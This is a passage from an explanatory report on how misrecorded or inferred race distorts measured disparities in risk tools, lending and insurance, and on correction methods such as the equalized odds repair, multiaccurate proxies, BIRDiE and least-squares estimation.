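| White, true | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| Black, true | 300 | 105 | 35% |
| Hispanic, true | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| White, recorded | 670 | 151 | 22.5% |
| Black, recorded | 300 | 105 | 35% |
| Hispanic, recorded | 30 | 9 | 30% |

The recorded white group now includes 170 Hispanic defendants, 51 of them detained, which raises the group's detention rate to 22.5%. The Hispanic–white gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to 7.5, and the Black–white gap shrinks from 15 to 12.5 even though the clerks recorded every Black defendant correctly.

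The Hispanic–white gap follows the two-group formula. Everyone recorded as Hispanic is Hispanic, and 75% of the people recorded as white are white, so the measured gap is 0.75 times the true gap. The Black–white gap follows a different formula because about 25% of the people recorded as white are Hispanic. The measured gap is the true gap minus 25% of the difference between the Hispanic and white rates. If the court detained only 10% of Hispanic defendants, the recorded white rate would fall to 17.5%, and the measured Black–white gap would be 17.5 points instead of 15. Errors unrelated to the outcome can therefore exaggerate a gap when there are more than two groups.

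These errors can also distort a percentage reduction. Suppose the court cuts the Black detention rate to 27.5% and leaves the other rates alone. The true Black–white gap halves, from 15 points to 7.5, but the recorded gap falls by 60%, from 12.5 to 5. If the Black rate fell to 22%, it would be below the recorded white rate of 22.5% but still above the true white rate of 20%. An analyst who dropped the defendants recorded as Hispanic and used the two-group formula would miss this problem, because most Hispanic defendants would still be in the file as white. IARC similarly warns that in studies that sort people into several levels of exposure to a hazard, classification errors unrelated to disease can make the risk at a middle level look too high, and can even reverse the trend across levels.

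The shrinkage was uneven in insurance data from North Carolina. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, matched about 1.85 million voters who had reported their own race to the average car insurance premium for their ZIP code, age and sex. They then inferred each voter's race from first name, surname and address. To isolate the effect of mixing the groups, they assigned each voter the average premium for their self-reported race and compared the average assigned premium across the inferred groups.

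Black voters' true premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters'. Among the people labelled Black, 74% were Black and 22% were white, and the group's average premium was $2.08 above the true white average. The people labelled white included 140,072 Black voters, and the average for everyone labelled white was $0.37 above the true white average. This mixing of groups alone reduced the Black–white gap to $1.71, a fall of 36%. The Asian–white gap fell by only 18%, although just 67% of the people labelled Asian were Asian. Most of the others came from a residual category of other races, whose premiums were also well above those of white voters, so including them did not lower the Asian average. With several groups, the effect of mislabelling depends on who is added to a group as well as how many. According to Kurbucz, a single number captures the distortion for two groups, but several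 groups require a matrix, and some comparisons can be distorted far more than others.

### Rates per resident

In the detention example, the recorded Hispanic detention rate was correct because the clerks' errors removed 85% of the Hispanic defendants and 85% of the Hispanic detainees. The errors only made the estimate less precise, since the court had to base it on 30 people instead of 200.

A rate per resident lacks this protection. Researchers usually divide an agency's count of detainees by a census count of residents, so the agency's errors change the numerator but not the denominator. Suppose the county has 10,000 Hispanic and 50,000 white residents, and the true detention rates are 6 per 1,000 Hispanic residents and 2 per 1,000 white residents. Using the court's file, researchers would count 9 Hispanic detainees instead of 60, which would lower the Hispanic rate by 85%, to 0.9 per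 1,000. The white rate would rise to 3 per 1,000. The white rate would then appear to be more than three times the Hispanic rate, when the Hispanic rate is actually three times the white rate. The share of recorded Hispanic defendants in detention would still be 30%.

### When the errors depend on the outcome

The two-group formula assumed that members of a have the same flag rate whether the file lists them in a or in b. Suppose they don't. Let s be the flag rate of true members of a listed in a, minus the flag rate of true members of a listed in b. Let t be the same difference for true members of b: the rate of those listed in a minus the rate of those listed in b. If the file misplaces a share m of group a and a share n of group b, the four rates are:

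- members of a listed in a: x + m × s
- members of a listed in b: x − (1 − m) × s
- members of b listed in a: y + (1 − n) × t
- members of b listed in b: y − n × t

Putting these into the weighted averages gives:

measured gap = (p + q − 1) × (x − y) + v × s + w × t

Here v = p × m + (1 − q) × (1 − m), and w = q × n + (1 − p) × (1 − n). Neither weight can be negative. When the errors do not depend on the outcome, s and t are zero and the expression reduces to the earlier formula. Chasalow and colleagues derive an equivalent expression for labels based on surnames.

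The extra terms can be much larger than the true gap. Chen and colleagues give a second lending example in which the lender favours race b within each neighbourhood. In the rich neighbourhood, it approves 70% of the 70 applicants of race a and 80% of the 30 of race b. In the poor one, it approves 20% of the 30 applicants of race a and 30% of the 70 of race b. Race a still has the higher approval rate overall, 55% against 45%, because more of its applicants live in the rich neighbourhood. If an analyst labels everyone in the rich neighbourhood a and everyone in the poor one b, both purities are 0.7, and mixing alone would shrink the 10-point gap to 4 points. Within each race, applicants labelled a have an approval rate 50 points higher than those labelled b. The two extra terms each have a weight of 0.42, so together they add 42 points, and the analyst measures a gap of 46 points.

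The extra terms can also reverse the sign. Suppose the groups are equal in size, the file misplaces a share m of each, and s and t both equal −d. People listed in a then have a lower flag rate than people of the same race listed in b. The formula becomes:

measured gap = (1 − 2m) × true gap − 4m(1 − m) × d

If group a truly has the higher rate and m is below one half, the measured gap is negative whenever d exceeds the true gap multiplied by (1 − 2m) ÷ [4m(1 − m)]. When the file records a tenth of each group under the wrong race, that multiplier is about 2.2. A true gap of 2 points would therefore appear reversed if d exceeded about 4.4 points, and a gap of 20 points would appear reversed only if d exceeded about 44 points. If there is no true gap, any d above zero creates a false one.

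This makes an improvement harder to measure as the true gap shrinks. The old and new tools had true gaps of 20 and 10 points, which appeared in the file as 12 and 6. If outcome-dependent errors added 6 points to both, the court would measure 18 and 12. It would correctly find that the gap had shrunk, but by a third instead of a half. If the errors added different amounts for the two tools, even the direction could be wrong.

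In the North Carolina data, the extra terms more than offset the shrinkage from mixing. Xin and colleagues found a Black–white gap in actual premiums of $3.42 a month when they compared the inferred groups. The true gap was $2.66, and mixing alone would have shrunk it to $1.71. The errors in inferred race varied with the racial make-up of ZIP codes, and so did premiums. Adjusting for age and sex still left a larger gap with inferred race ($3.26) than with self-reported race ($2.55). Adjusting for local income, poverty and unemployment as well reduced these gaps to $2.27 and $1.74. An analyst who knew how often the labels were wrong, but assumed that the errors were unrelated to premiums, would have scaled the unadjusted $3.42 up to about $5.30, twice the true gap.

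## Proving that an intervention reduces disparity without knowing its size

A court that doesn't know how large a racial gap is may still be able to prove that a change to its risk tool narrows the gap. In 2019, Awasthi and colleagues published such a proof for the equalized odds repair, which randomly changes some of a tool's predictions to give both racial groups the same error rates.

### The equalized odds repair

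Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro introduced the repair in 2016. The designer adjusts the predictions of a finished classifier, such as the county court's tool A, without retraining it. The repaired prediction depends only on the tool's original prediction and the defendant's race. Two possible predictions and two groups make four combinations, and the designer chooses a probability of flagging the defendant for each.

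Call the probability that a flagged person stays flagged "keep", and the probability that an unflagged person gains a flag "add". Each group has its own pair. Within a group:

repaired false positive rate = old rate × keep + (1 − old rate) × add

The same formula holds for the true positive rate. The designer chooses the four probabilities that give the fewest wrong predictions while making each repaired rate equal across the groups. Choosing them is a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem that a computer solves quickly.

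Tool A has a false positive rate of 30% for Black defendants and 15% for white defendants, and true positive rates of 65% and 55%. The best repair keeps 96% of the flags on Black defendants and adds none. It keeps every flag on white defendants and also flags 16% of the white defendants whom tool A had not flagged. Both groups then have a false positive rate of 28.7% and a true positive rate of 62.3%. The number of wrong predictions among the 2,000 defendants rises from 560 to about 638. The repair closes the gap mostly by making the tool worse for white defendants, whose false positive rate nearly doubles.

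### Misrecorded race at the design stage

The court needs to know race twice, first to calculate the four probabilities and then to apply them to new defendants. Awasthi and colleagues allow errors in race at the first stage but not the second. They make two assumptions about the data used to calculate the probabilities. The first is that, among people with the same true race and outcome, errors in recorded race are unrelated to the original predictions. The second is that, for each outcome, the shares of the two groups that are mislabelled add up to no more than one, and neither group is wholly mislabelled. Under these assumptions, the repair cannot widen the true gap in either rate, and it narrows any gap if the shares add up to less than one. The theorem covers only two groups and a yes-or-no prediction, and it does not account for sampling error.

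The simplest case is a clerk who mislabels the same share of each group at random. This is what the repair would do to tool A:

| Share of each group mislabelled | False positive gap in the file before repair | True false positive gap after repair | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 points | 0 points | 638 |
| 10% | 12.0 points | 2.8 points | 623 |
| 20% | 9.0 points | 5.7 points | 608 |
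| 30% | 6.0 points | 8.7 points | 593 |
| 40% | 3.0 points | 11.8 points | 577 |
| 50% | 0 points | 15.0 points | 560 |

With perfect labels, the designer sees the whole gap and removes it. When half of each group is mislabelled, the two recorded groups have the same racial mix, so tool A already looks fair and the designer leaves it alone. Between these extremes, the recorded gap is in the right direction but smaller than the true one, and the designer removes roughly the recorded amount.

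A weaker correction also usually reduces accuracy less. In most of their experiments, Awasthi and colleagues found that a repair designed with faulty labels made no more mistakes than one designed with correct labels. They proved this only for a balanced case, in which every combination of group and outcome is equally common and the clerk mislabels everyone at the same rate. They had conjectured that this always held, but then found a simulation in which a small amount of mislabelling raised the error rate from 40% to 40.7%.

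### How the guarantee fails

Awasthi and colleagues also showed that breaking either assumption can leave a classifier with a larger gap than it started with. In lending terms, their example for the first assumption is a model that approves 65% of the creditworthy applicants in group a and 60% of those in group b, and rejects everyone who would default. The file is correct except that it lists 15% of the creditworthy applicants rejected from group a, or about 5% of the group's creditworthy applicants, as members of group b.

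Moving rejected people from group a to group b raises group a's recorded approval rate to about 69% and lowers group b's to about 57%, so a true gap of 5 points looks like nearly 12. The designer overcorrects by keeping only 83% of group a's approvals. Group a's true approval rate falls to 54%, which leaves a 6-point gap in the opposite direction.

The second assumption fails when the labels are closer to swapped than to correct. The designer then adjusts in the wrong direction, and the true gap grows.

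The second assumption is easy to satisfy, but the first often isn't. Awasthi and colleagues consider the first assumption very plausible when someone predicts race from surnames and creditworthiness from income. It is less plausible with BISG, which also uses addresses, because people of the same race tend to have different incomes in different neighbourhoods.

They tested the repair on the COMPAS data and on the Adult dataset, a standard set of US census records used to predict income. When they flipped group labels at random, the results roughly matched the theory's predictions. They then violated the first assumption by flipping labels only for people the classifier had misclassified. In that case, the repaired classifier's gap on the Adult data grew sharply even at moderate error rates.

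In another test, Awasthi and colleagues used survey records of 1,885 people to predict drug use and guessed each person's gender from two personality scores. The guesses were wrong 40% of the time. For amphetamines, the repair still cut the gender gap from 8.5 to 7.6 points among users and from 10.6 to 6.5 points among non-users. For cannabis, the gap among non-users rose from 5.2 to 7.3 points. They attribute this increase to the limited sample, since a repair designed with correct gender labels also widened that gap. A practitioner with a few hundred records could also see a gap widen for this reason.

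More recent tests suggest that the effect of noise depends on the method. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) tried several fairness methods on artificial records generated with random noise to protect privacy, and found that the equalized odds repair consistently reduced disparities. But random label errors did much more harm to the method in *FairSplit* (2026), which adjusts a model during training. On a collection of celebrity photographs, that method kept most of its benefit when 10% of group labels were wrong (a gap in positive predictions of about 28 points) but lost all of it at 30% (a gap of about 53 points). Awasthi and colleagues' theorem would still guarantee some improvement from the equalized odds repair at a 30% error rate.

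A correction can also widen a disparity for reasons unrelated to faulty labels. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) describes a university early warning system that wrongly classed 56% of struggling international students as likely to do well, compared with 44% of struggling domestic students. After a correction meant to reduce the disparity, the international figure rose to 77% and the domestic figure did not change. The paper attributes the increase to the assumptions built into the correction method.

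### Race when the tool is in use

The repaired tool needs each person's race whenever it makes a decision, even if its designer had perfect data. *Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates* (2025) lists this as one of the main practical limitations of such methods. US lenders may not base decisions on race, so they could not use the repair. The county court would have to tell some white defendants that it had flagged them because of a random draw that applied only to white people.

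If the court went ahead with the repair, it would probably have only police entries to apply it with, which breaks the theorem's assumption that race is correct at this stage. Suppose the police mislabel the race of a fifth of each group, and the court uses their entries both to design the repair and to apply it. The actual gap in false positive rates falls from 15 points to 9, instead of to 5.7, but the gap measured with the police entries is zero. The repair still reduces the disparity in this example, but Awasthi and colleagues did not prove that it always would, and they list errors in race at the time of application as a question for future work.

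*Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) gives another example of what can go wrong. When a model receives each person's true group, half of each group scores above a certain level. When it receives each person's most likely group instead, half of one group scores above that level and only a quarter of the other does.

### Training on proxy groups

A lender that can't use race in its decisions can still use it to train an accurate model that keeps the racial gap small, and then run the model without race data. If it has no race data for training either, it can try a substitute for it.

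*Proxy Fairness* (Gupta, Cotter and colleagues, 2018) tested whether making a model fairer to substitute groups also makes it fairer to the real ones. Some of the substitutes were related to the real groups, and others had little apparent connection with them. In one test, a model was supposed to recommend small, medium and large local businesses as often as the training data warranted. The average error was 9.3 percentage points. Adjusting the scores by the number of photos users had posted of each business reduced the error to 6.6 points, while adjusting them by business size reduced it to 0.3.

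The substitute groups helped with some measures of fairness and barely helped with others. With gender as a substitute for race on the Adult data, the average difference between the share of a racial group predicted to have high incomes and the share that actually had them fell from 3.7 points to 2.2, almost as low as with race itself. But the average difference between a racial group's true positive rate and the overall rate fell only from 8.7 points to 8.5, compared with 4.7 with race.

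Using more detailed groups did not always help either. Gupta and colleagues adjusted another model separately for 24 languages, some with very few examples. Its fairness across languages improved on the training data but got worse on new data, even though the language labels were correct.

Awasthi and colleagues present their theorem as support for this approach, but it concerns a repair with only four adjustable probabilities, applied to an existing classifier. It does not cover a model trained from scratch on substitute groups.

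### Tuning to the errors

A model with many parameters can shrink the measured gap by changing decisions about people whose race is misrecorded. For example, a lender might guess race from neighbourhood, recording everyone in a rich area as race a and everyone in a poor area as race b. Its old model approves 70% of race a applicants and 50% of race b applicants in both areas, so among applicants of the same race, errors in recorded race are unrelated to the model's decisions.

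| | Applicants | Old model approves | New model approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich area, race a | 70 | 49 | 49 |
| Rich area, race b | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Poor area, race a | 30 | 21 | 29 |
| Poor area, race b | 70 | 35 | 35 |

The recorded approval rates under the old model are 64% and 56%, a gap of 8 points, while the true gap is 20. The lender trains a new model to close the recorded gap with as little loss of accuracy as possible, which it does by approving the eight next most creditworthy applicants in the poor area. If all eight are of race a, both recorded rates become 64% and the recorded gap disappears. But the true rates are now 78% and 50%, so the true gap has grown from 20 points to 28.

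The lender didn't intend this. Checking the errors against the old model would have found no problem, because the new model created the dependence. Among applicants of race a, the new model approves 70% of those whose race is recorded correctly and 97% of those recorded as race b. Testing it on new applicants would not reveal the problem if the lender guessed their race in the same way. Dividing the measured gap by the attenuation factor would not help either, because the measured gap is zero.

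Lenders that pick the fairest of thousands of candidate models take a similar risk, though Black and colleagues do not report that any lender ended up with a larger true gap. Some models may look fair because they favour applicants whose inferred race is wrong, and a search that uses only inferred race cannot distinguish these from models with a smaller true gap.

Training on guessed groups can still greatly reduce the disparity between true groups. In an example from *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, the true groups' average scores originally differ by 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. After an adjustment gives both guessed groups exactly the same score distribution, the true groups' averages differ by 0.05 in the opposite direction. The paper presents the example as proof that fairness between guessed groups does not imply fairness between true ones, because 40% of one true group and 60%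 of the other fall in the lower half of the score range after the adjustment.

### Proxies built to prevent this

In *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness*, Diana, Gill and colleagues (2022) design a proxy for race that stays reliable while a model is being trained. They assume one organisation has race data and another wants to build a fair model without it. The first organisation uses its data to construct the proxy, a formula that gives each person a number based on features other than race. The second uses that number in place of race during training.

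The usual goal for such a formula is to guess each individual's race as accurately as possible. Diana and colleagues instead require it to get group averages right for every model that the second organisation might choose. If the aim is equal error rates, the rate calculated with the proxy must be close to the true rate for each group and each possible model:

(sum of true membership over the people the model gets wrong) ÷ (sum over everyone) ≈ (sum of the proxy over the people the model gets wrong) ÷ (sum over everyone)

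True membership is 1 for people in the group and 0 for everyone else. The proxy is called "multiaccurate" because it has to be right on average for many sets of people at once. For equal approval rates, the relevant sets are the people each model approves. The neighbourhood labels in the lending example fail this test. The new model approves 78 people of race a and 50 of race b, but the labels count 64 of each.

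A multiaccurate proxy can work even if it is poor at guessing any one person's race. If it is accurate to within 1 percentage point for every group and every possible model, a model with no gap according to the proxy has a true gap of at most 2 points. This result gives more than the direction of change, because it limits how much disparity can remain.

Diana and colleagues tested the method on census survey data from New York State, dividing people into white and non-white. When predicting whether someone earned more than $50,000, models trained with the proxy had a racial gap in error rates about 0.3 points larger than models trained with actual race, and an overall error rate about 1 point higher. On some other tasks, the models trained with the proxy exceeded the intended limit on the gap. The researchers could detect each of these failures while training the proxy, but only because they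 had the true group labels.

A lender may be able to obtain self-reported race for a small sample of its own applicants. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* uses such a sample to constrain a model trained on inferred race for the full dataset. The training method limits the measured gap and uses the sample to check how the model's predictions relate to true and inferred race. It rejects solutions in which that relationship would let the true gap exceed the measured one. This restricts the kind of tuning that misled the lender, although the check is only approximate because the sample is small.

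A designer who has no records that combine race with outcomes can aim to reduce the largest gap that might exist. *Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors* (Bharti, Yi and Sulam, 2022) shows how to do this without assuming that errors in guessing people's group are unrelated to the predictions. The method requires knowing how often the guesses are wrong in each direction. In one simulation, where the guesses were wrong for about 4% of people, all in the same direction, the ordinary equalized odds repair increased the largest possible gap in false positive rates, while the paper's modified repair reduced it.

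Bharti and colleagues also tested the modified repair on chest X-rays, using software that predicted each patient's sex with 2.3% error. The repair lowered the largest possible gap in true positive rates from about 10 percentage points to 6. They acknowledge that this does not prove that the true gap fell. The ordinary repair left a smaller true gap than the modified one in this test, but a designer without data on the patients' sex could not have known that.

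*Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to making predicted risks match actual rates within each group. The method needs only the overall error rate of each guessed group. Like the approach it extends, it reduces the worst case without proving that the true disparity falls.

### How much disparity remains

Awasthi and colleagues' proof contains a limit on the gap that the repair can leave. For each outcome:

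remaining gap ≤ original true gap × (share of the recorded Black group who are white + share of the recorded white group who are Black)

The term in brackets is one minus the attenuation factor, so the limit is the original true gap minus the original recorded gap. The repair therefore removes at least as many points from the true gap as there were in the original recorded gap. When the police mislabel a fifth of tool A's defendants, the true false positive gap is 15 points and the recorded gap is 9, so the limit is 6. The repair removes 9.3 points of the true gap and leaves 5.7.

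If the theorem's assumptions hold, the court can therefore put a minimum on the improvement without knowing how bad its records are, but it cannot put a useful maximum on the gap that remains. A recorded gap of 9 points could come from a true gap of 10 points and fairly good records, in which case at most 1 point would remain after the repair. It could also come from a true gap of 30 points and very poor records, in which case as many as 21 points could remain. Judges who would accept no more than 5 points could not tell from the recorded gap whether the repaired tool was good enough.

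## Estimating the size when race is inferred

A court without records of its defendants' race can still try to estimate the size of a racial gap. It takes the probability that each defendant belongs to each race, usually from BISG, and combines these probabilities with the defendants' outcomes. The common ways of combining them can give very different estimates from the same data.

Suppose a file covers 1,000 defendants from one neighbourhood, all of them Black or white. Based on their surnames, half have an 80% probability of being Black and half have a 20% probability. The probabilities are correct, so the first half contains 400 Black and 100 white defendants, and the second contains 100 Black and 400 white. The judge detains 40% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants, whatever their surname. The file lists surnames but not race, so an analyst can't see this 20-point gap, only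 that the judge detained 180 of the first 500 defendants (36%) and 120 of the second 500 (24%).

### Thresholding and weighting

Thresholding assigns each person a single race. The simplest version picks the most likely one, so the court would count the first 500 people as Black and the second 500 as white, and would measure a gap of 12 points. Another version assigns a race only when its probability passes a cut-off, such as 80%, and drops everyone else.

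Thresholding distorts even simple counts. Chasalow and colleagues found that assigning each Florida voter their most likely race overstated the white share of the electorate by 5.8 percentage points, while averaging the voters' race probabilities understated it by 1.4 points.

Weighting counts each person partly in every group, in proportion to the probabilities:

weighted detention rate for Black defendants = (sum of the probabilities of being Black over detained people) ÷ (sum of those probabilities over everyone)

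In the example this is (0.8 × 180 + 0.2 × 120) ÷ 500, or 33.6%. The same calculation gives 26.4% for white defendants. The estimated gap is 7.2 percentage points, which is further from the true gap than the thresholded figure.

The method goes wrong because it treats people with the same name and address data as if they had the same detention rate regardless of race. Chen and colleagues worked out the resulting bias. In the first half of the file, 32% of people are both Black and detained. Weighting credits Black defendants with 80% of the 36% detention rate, which is only 28.8%. The difference, 3.2%, is the covariance between being Black and being detained among people with the same name and address data. It is also 3.2% in the second half. In a large file:

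weighted rate − true rate = −(average covariance) ÷ (the group's share of the population)

Black defendants are half the population, so their weighted rate is too low by 3.2% ÷ 0.5, or 6.4 points. The white rate is too high by the same amount.

Weighting understates the gap if Black defendants have a higher detention rate than white defendants with the same surname and address, and overstates it if a decision-maker favours the worse-off group within each neighbourhood. It is unbiased if detention rates don't differ by race among people with the same name and address data.

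### When thresholding overstates a gap

Chen and colleagues tested both methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, inferring race only from the racial mix of each applicant's census tract. Weighting understated the gaps in approval rates between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while thresholding overstated them. Chasalow and colleagues proved that labeling each person with their most likely race shrinks the estimated gap, but their proof applies only within a single area and only if surname is unrelated to the outcome within each race, so the two results do not conflict.

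A county-wide comparison also picks up differences between areas. Suppose a county has two neighbourhoods with 1,000 defendants each. North has 700 Black and 300 white defendants, South has the reverse, and judges detain more people from North. Some surnames are five times as common among Black defendants as among white ones, and others are five times as common among white defendants, but 70% of each group have surnames that are equally common in both. Almost everyone in that 70% is labelled by neighbourhood alone, so 89% of North's defendants are labelled Black and 89% of South's are labelled white.

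| | Black detention rate | White detention rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, true race | 45% | 35% | 10 points |
| North, likeliest race | 42.5% | 38.2% | 4.3 points |
| South, true race | 15% | 5% | 10 points |
| South, likeliest race | 11.8% | 7.5% | 4.3 points |
| County, true race | 36% | 14% | 22 points |
| County, likeliest race | 39.1% | 10.9% | 28.2 points |

The gap shrinks within each neighbourhood, as Chasalow and colleagues' result requires. But the labels make the county look more segregated than it is, so the difference between North and South adds too much to the county-wide gap. If people of the same race had been detained at the same rate in both neighbourhoods, the county-wide gap would have shrunk too. Weighting gives 14.6 points for this county, so the two methods err in opposite directions, as they did in the mortgage data.

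Changing the cut-off does not reliably reduce the error. When Chen and colleagues raised the cut-off from 50% to 90%, the share of applications they could not classify rose from 6.5% to 63%, and the overstatement grew. They caution that the error was smaller at the lower cut-off because two opposing biases happened to offset each other.

### BIRDiE

Cory McCartan and colleagues propose a different assumption in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*. Their method, BIRDiE (Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation), lets race affect the outcome directly but assumes that surname does not. Under this assumption, for example, white voters named Smith are as likely to register as Democrats as white voters named Thomas in the same area.

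Each surname in an area then provides an equation:

detention rate for the surname = sum over races of (probability of the race given surname and area × detention rate for that race in the area)

The one-neighbourhood example has two such equations, with B and W as the Black and white detention rates:

36% = 0.8 × B + 0.2 × W

24% = 0.2 × B + 0.8 × W

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 12 points = 0.6 × (B − W), so the gap is 20 points, with B at 40% and W at 20%. A real area usually has many more surnames than racial groups, so there are more equations than unknowns. The surnames must differ enough in their racial mix for the equations to have a single solution.

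With real data, solving the equations directly can produce impossible rates, such as a negative one. BIRDiE instead fits a statistical model that keeps every rate between 0 and 100% and can share information between areas. It starts with provisional rates and uses each person's outcome to update their race probabilities. In the example, 160 of the 180 people detained in the first half of the file were Black, so a detained person from that half has an 89% probability of being Black. BIRDiE then recalculates the rates from the updated probabilities and repeats both steps until the results barely change.

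McCartan and colleagues tested BIRDiE on 1 million North Carolina voters whose self-reported race they knew. Black voters were 54.6 percentage points more likely than white voters to be registered Democrats. Weighting gave an estimate of 24.1 points, thresholding gave 32.5, and two versions of BIRDiE gave 47.9 and 48.5. Sampling error was negligible with so many records, so BIRDiE's remaining error of about 6 points is bias. An error that size could lead a court with a 5-point tolerance to the wrong decision.

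They also checked the surname assumption by sorting surnames into nine groups by likely origin. People with names such as Smith and Williams were slightly more likely to be Republicans than other voters of the same race in the same county. Allowing for these differences changed the estimated registration rates by 1 point on average and 3.6 points at most. The race probabilities for voters registered in 2022 relied on 2010 census data, which may explain some of the remaining error.

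BIRDiE can also estimate gaps in error rates. The county court would treat each combination of flag and rearrest as a separate outcome, estimate how common each one is in each group, and calculate the false positive rates from these estimates. This would require surname to be unrelated to both the flag and rearrest among people of the same race in the same area. In the North Carolina data, McCartan and colleagues used this approach to estimate party registration separately for people who had and had not voted in 2020. Its overall error was about a third of the error from thresholding and a quarter of the error from weighting.

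BISG can supply the probabilities for BIRDiE only where a table of surnames by race exists. Chasalow and colleagues' method, ℓBISG, replaces the table with lists of names typical of each racial group, which a language model can generate. It clusters similar names, then compares the places where each cluster is common to the places where each group lives. This corrects for misleading entries in the lists, such as "Lee", which was on the generated list of Asian surnames even though most Florida voters named Lee are white or Black. BIRDiE's disparity estimates were nearly identical whether the probabilities came from ℓBISG or BISG.

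### Least squares and the condition number

Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, solve similar equations by least squares, a standard way of fitting a line to data:

estimated group rates = (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ΦᵀY

Φ is a table of race probabilities with a row for each person and a column for each race, and Y lists each person's outcome as 1 or 0. The formula gives the group rates that best predict the outcomes from the probabilities. For the one-neighbourhood file, it gives the correct rates of 40% and 20%.

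When the probabilities come from BISG, this estimator needs a stronger assumption than BIRDiE does. Among people of the same race, the outcome must be unrelated to both surname and address. That assumption fails in the county with two neighbourhoods, where least squares would estimate detention rates of 53% for Black defendants and −3% for white defendants, a gap of 56 points instead of 22. Solving the equations separately in each neighbourhood and combining the results would give the right answer. So would using probabilities based only on surname, which Fisher and colleagues recommend when place affects the outcome. But those probabilities contain less information, so the court would need more records for the same precision.

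Fisher and colleagues tested the method on 54,248 mortgage applications from the Los Angeles area in 2023. The records included applicants' race but not their surnames, so the researchers assigned each applicant a surname at random, using the census frequencies for that person's race. The surname assumption therefore held by design. The true approval rate for Black applicants was 86.9% of the white rate. The typical error in this ratio was 10.6 percentage points with weighting and 2.2 points with the best version of least squares.

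Part of that improvement came from better information about who applies for mortgages. Hispanic people made up 45% of the area's population but only 17% of the applicants. The weighting estimate started from the population figure, while the least squares estimate started from 26%, a figure adjusted for applicants' incomes.

All these methods need names or addresses that help predict race. Suppose the surnames in the one-neighbourhood example gave probabilities of 52% and 48% instead of 80% and 20%. The same 20-point gap would then produce detention rates of 30.4% and 29.6% in the two halves of the file. To recover the gap, the court would divide this 0.8-point difference by 0.04, the difference between the two probabilities. If chance changed the difference in detention rates by 1 point, the estimated gap would change by 25 points.

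The condition number of the table Φ, its largest singular value divided by its smallest, indicates how much small changes in the outcomes can change the estimated rates. It is 1.7 for the original surnames and 25 for the nearly uninformative ones. In the Los Angeles test, it was between 6 and 10 with surname and address, and between 19 and 36 with surname alone. Fisher and colleagues recommend checking the condition number before relying on a point estimate from any method, but they give no cut-off and have not yet tested how closely it tracks the actual error.

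Kurbucz reports condition numbers for two audits, but calculates them from a different matrix, so they are not on the same scale. In an audit of racial gaps in income, the condition number was 31, and two of the three estimated gaps between groups were about seven times their true size. The race probabilities drew on occupation and other facts that affect income directly, and the high condition number magnified the resulting error.

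The other audit covered voter turnout in a North Carolina county and had a condition number of 4.1. Its estimates were close to the true Hispanic–white and Asian–white gaps, which were both more than half a standard deviation. But it estimated the Black–white gap at 0.011 standard deviations, when the true gap was 0.076. Assigning each voter their most likely race gave a closer estimate of 0.040. A low condition number means that the data can support an estimate if the assumptions hold, but it doesn't show that they hold.

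### Using the outcome to infer race

BISG gives two people with the same surname and address the same race probabilities even if only one was detained. In the one-neighbourhood example, it implies that 56% of the detained defendants are Black, when the true share is 67%.

*Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Durvasula and colleagues, 2024) corrects this with records from the same setting that include people's race. One method combines these records with census counts to estimate each census tract's racial mix separately for each outcome, then applies the surname probabilities. The other uses a machine learning model to predict race from BISG's probabilities, the outcome and facts such as income.

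The new predictions give an estimate of each group's rate:

group's detention rate = (predicted number of detained people in the group) ÷ (predicted number of people in the group)

If the predictions are right on average among detained people and among everyone else, the court would count 200 Black people among the detained and 300 among the rest. Their detention rate would be 200 ÷ 500, the correct 40%. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues proved that this condition, which they call mean consistency, removes the bias in a large file, even if no individual prediction is right.

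The first method estimated the racial make-up of North Carolina's political parties almost perfectly in a sample of about 200,000 voters, and the second came close to the true mortgage approval rates in five eastern states. But the researchers trained the models on the known race of half of the voters and 70% of the mortgage applicants. A court that knew the race of a random half of its defendants could calculate the gap directly from those records. The paper suggests that knowing race for a small number of people could be enough, but these tests do not show that it is.

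### Correcting error rates

*De-Biasing the Bias* (Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues, 2024) also derives the bias that weighting produces in estimates of error rates. For a group's false positive rate, the bias depends on e, the average error in the estimated probability of belonging to the group among people the tool wrongly flagged, and f, the same average among people it correctly left unflagged.

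bias = [(1 − weighted rate) × overall rate × e − weighted rate × (1 − overall rate) × f] ÷ (the group's share of people not rearrested)

Tool A, the county court's risk assessment tool, wrongly flagged 180 Black and 105 white defendants and correctly left 420 Black and 595 white defendants unflagged. Suppose the court has only race probabilities, which add up to 160 Black people among the 285 wrongly flagged and 440 among the 1,015 correctly left unflagged. The total of 600 is correct, so checking the overall racial mix would not reveal a problem. But the court would estimate a Black false positive rate of 26.7% instead of 30% and a white rate of 17.9% instead of 15%, so the estimated gap would be about 9 points instead of 15. Here e is about −7 percentage points and f is about +2, and the formula gives the 3.3-point error in the Black rate.

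The court could not calculate e or f without knowing people's race. Wastvedt and colleagues therefore have the analyst try a range of plausible values for e and f and report how the corrected rates change. They applied this to an algorithm for detecting osteoporosis and argued that errors in guessing patients' race from names and addresses were probably unrelated to the algorithm's mistakes. A court would find it harder to argue the same about rearrests, because both policing and the accuracy of inferred race vary between neighbourhoods.

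### Better guesses and worse estimates

A method that guesses individuals' race more accurately can give a worse estimate of the gap. Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information*, showed the same problem with gender. They trained a model to predict high incomes in the Adult census dataset, then estimated the gender gap in its true positive rate using several methods of guessing gender. The actual gap was 11.5 percentage points.

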